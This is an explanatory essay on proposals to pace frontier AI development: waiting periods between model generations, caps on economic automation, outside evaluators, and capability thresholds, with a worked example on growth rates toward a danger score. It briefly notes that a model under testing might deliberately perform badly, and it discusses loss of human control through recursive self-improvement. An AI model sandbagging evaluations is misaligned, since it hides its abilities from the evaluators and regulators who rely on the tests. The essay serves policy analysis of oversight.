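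A waiting period limits generation time directly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve later ones. Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary wait of 14 days.

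A fixed wait has little effect while progress is slow and a larger effect as it speeds up. If each generation would otherwise take a year, a 90-day wait makes it about 25% longer. If each would take 30 days, the same wait makes it four times as long. Any minimum wait also rules out a vertical asymptote, but its length still matters. If building a model took no time, a 14-day wait would allow 26 generations a year and a 90-day wait only four. If each generation doubled the AI's ability, it would improve 67-million-fold in a year with the 14-day wait and 16-fold with the 90-day wait.

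Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticizes the 14-day wait as hopelessly short. He calculates that if we are six model generations from losing control of AI, the waits would delay that loss by 84 days in total. By the same reasoning, 90-day waits would delay it by about a year and a half. Both figures overstate the delay, because researchers can keep using the previous model during each wait. Companies may also disagree with regulators about which models are significantly better. A new model can start on safety and security work at once, but some of that work may help make later models more capable.

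Another proposal would let AI automate only a fixed extra share of the world economy each year, such as 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points, so that its growth would be linear instead of exponential. At 0.6 points a year, AI would take 80 years to go from 2% of the economy to 50%. An international body would manage the limit somewhat as a central bank manages interest rates, and would tighten controls if automation went too fast. Supporters prefer economic figures to benchmarks because the figures are harder to game and everyone understands them.

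But this limit has the same weakness as GDP, because it restricts how widely people use AI, not what AI can do. A secret government system that advised a few officials would hardly count towards it. The automated share of an economy is also hard to measure, and Jones and Tonetti had to rely on ChatGPT's judgement to do it. A limit on ability would require regulators to choose a scale first, since the same progress can be linear in Elo points and exponential in the odds of winning.

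### Who would check

The companies hold most of the evidence needed to enforce any of these limits. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside them permanently, with much the same access as employees, as supervisors sometimes do in banks. Anthropic has committed to this.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives an idea of how well such checks can work. METR was able to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it might have helped rival developers. METR disclosed the restrictions and described where they mattered, but the public could not fully check the reasoning behind its conclusions.

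Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all. He notes that Anthropic was ahead when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing the race. A rule that delays everyone equally can protect whoever is ahead. Amodei's later proposals would give outsiders more power. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that a government or licensed testers could block both a model's release and its training inside a company.

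### Limiting the level

A capability threshold limits what a model can do before certain protections are in place, regardless of how quickly it gained its abilities. The safety frameworks of the leading AI companies largely work this way. Anthropic, for example, distinguishes models that could help someone make known chemical or biological weapons from models that could help create new ones. If a company finds that a model has crossed a threshold, it is supposed to strengthen its security and safeguards or hold the model back.

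At present, the companies mostly write their own thresholds and run many of the tests themselves. Amodei wants legal thresholds that would block training or release unless safety and security had improved enough to match. Pachocki's proposal also ties progress in AI to progress in protection rather than to the calendar, but it uses loss. As Kaplan describes it, companies would adopt common limits on loss and other measurements, and would cross each limit only after reaching a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

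Loss is a poor threshold by itself because nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. A limit on loss alone that allowed GPT-4o would also have allowed o3. Tests of particular abilities measure the danger more directly, but testers may not find the best way to use a model, and a model might deliberately do badly. Testers can also run out of questions that are hard enough, as METR's experience with long tasks shows. And a threshold can't protect against a danger that nobody thought to test for.

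### A slow system near danger and a fast one far below it

Suppose a test scores how much an AI model could help someone make a deadly virus, and 100 is the point at which this becomes dangerous. One company's model scores 95 and improves 2% a month. Another's scores 5 and improves 20% a month. The time each has left is

ln(100 / current score) / ln(1 + monthly growth).

| | Slow system | Fast system |
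|---|---|---|
| Score now | 95 | 5 |
| Growth per month | 2% | 20% |
| Breaks a 5% monthly limit? | No | Yes |
| Time until it reaches 100 | 2.6 months | 16 months |
| Score at which six months remain | 89 | 33 |

With a limit of 5% a month, the fast system would take about five years to reach 100 instead of 16 months. The limit would not affect the slow system, which becomes dangerous within three months. A threshold at 100 would stop both if testers noticed in time. But if they tested every three months, the fast system could score 58 on one test and 100 on the next, while the slow system could rise only about 6%.

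The faster a system is growing, therefore, the further below the danger level people should start to act. If they need six months to prepare, they should start on the fast system when it reaches 33, in a little over ten months. The slow system passed its warning level of 89 some time ago, so a regulator who looked only at speed would have inspected the wrong company first.

Using the formula requires knowing the point where the danger begins. Better protection, such as a vaccine, can move that point even if neither model slows down.
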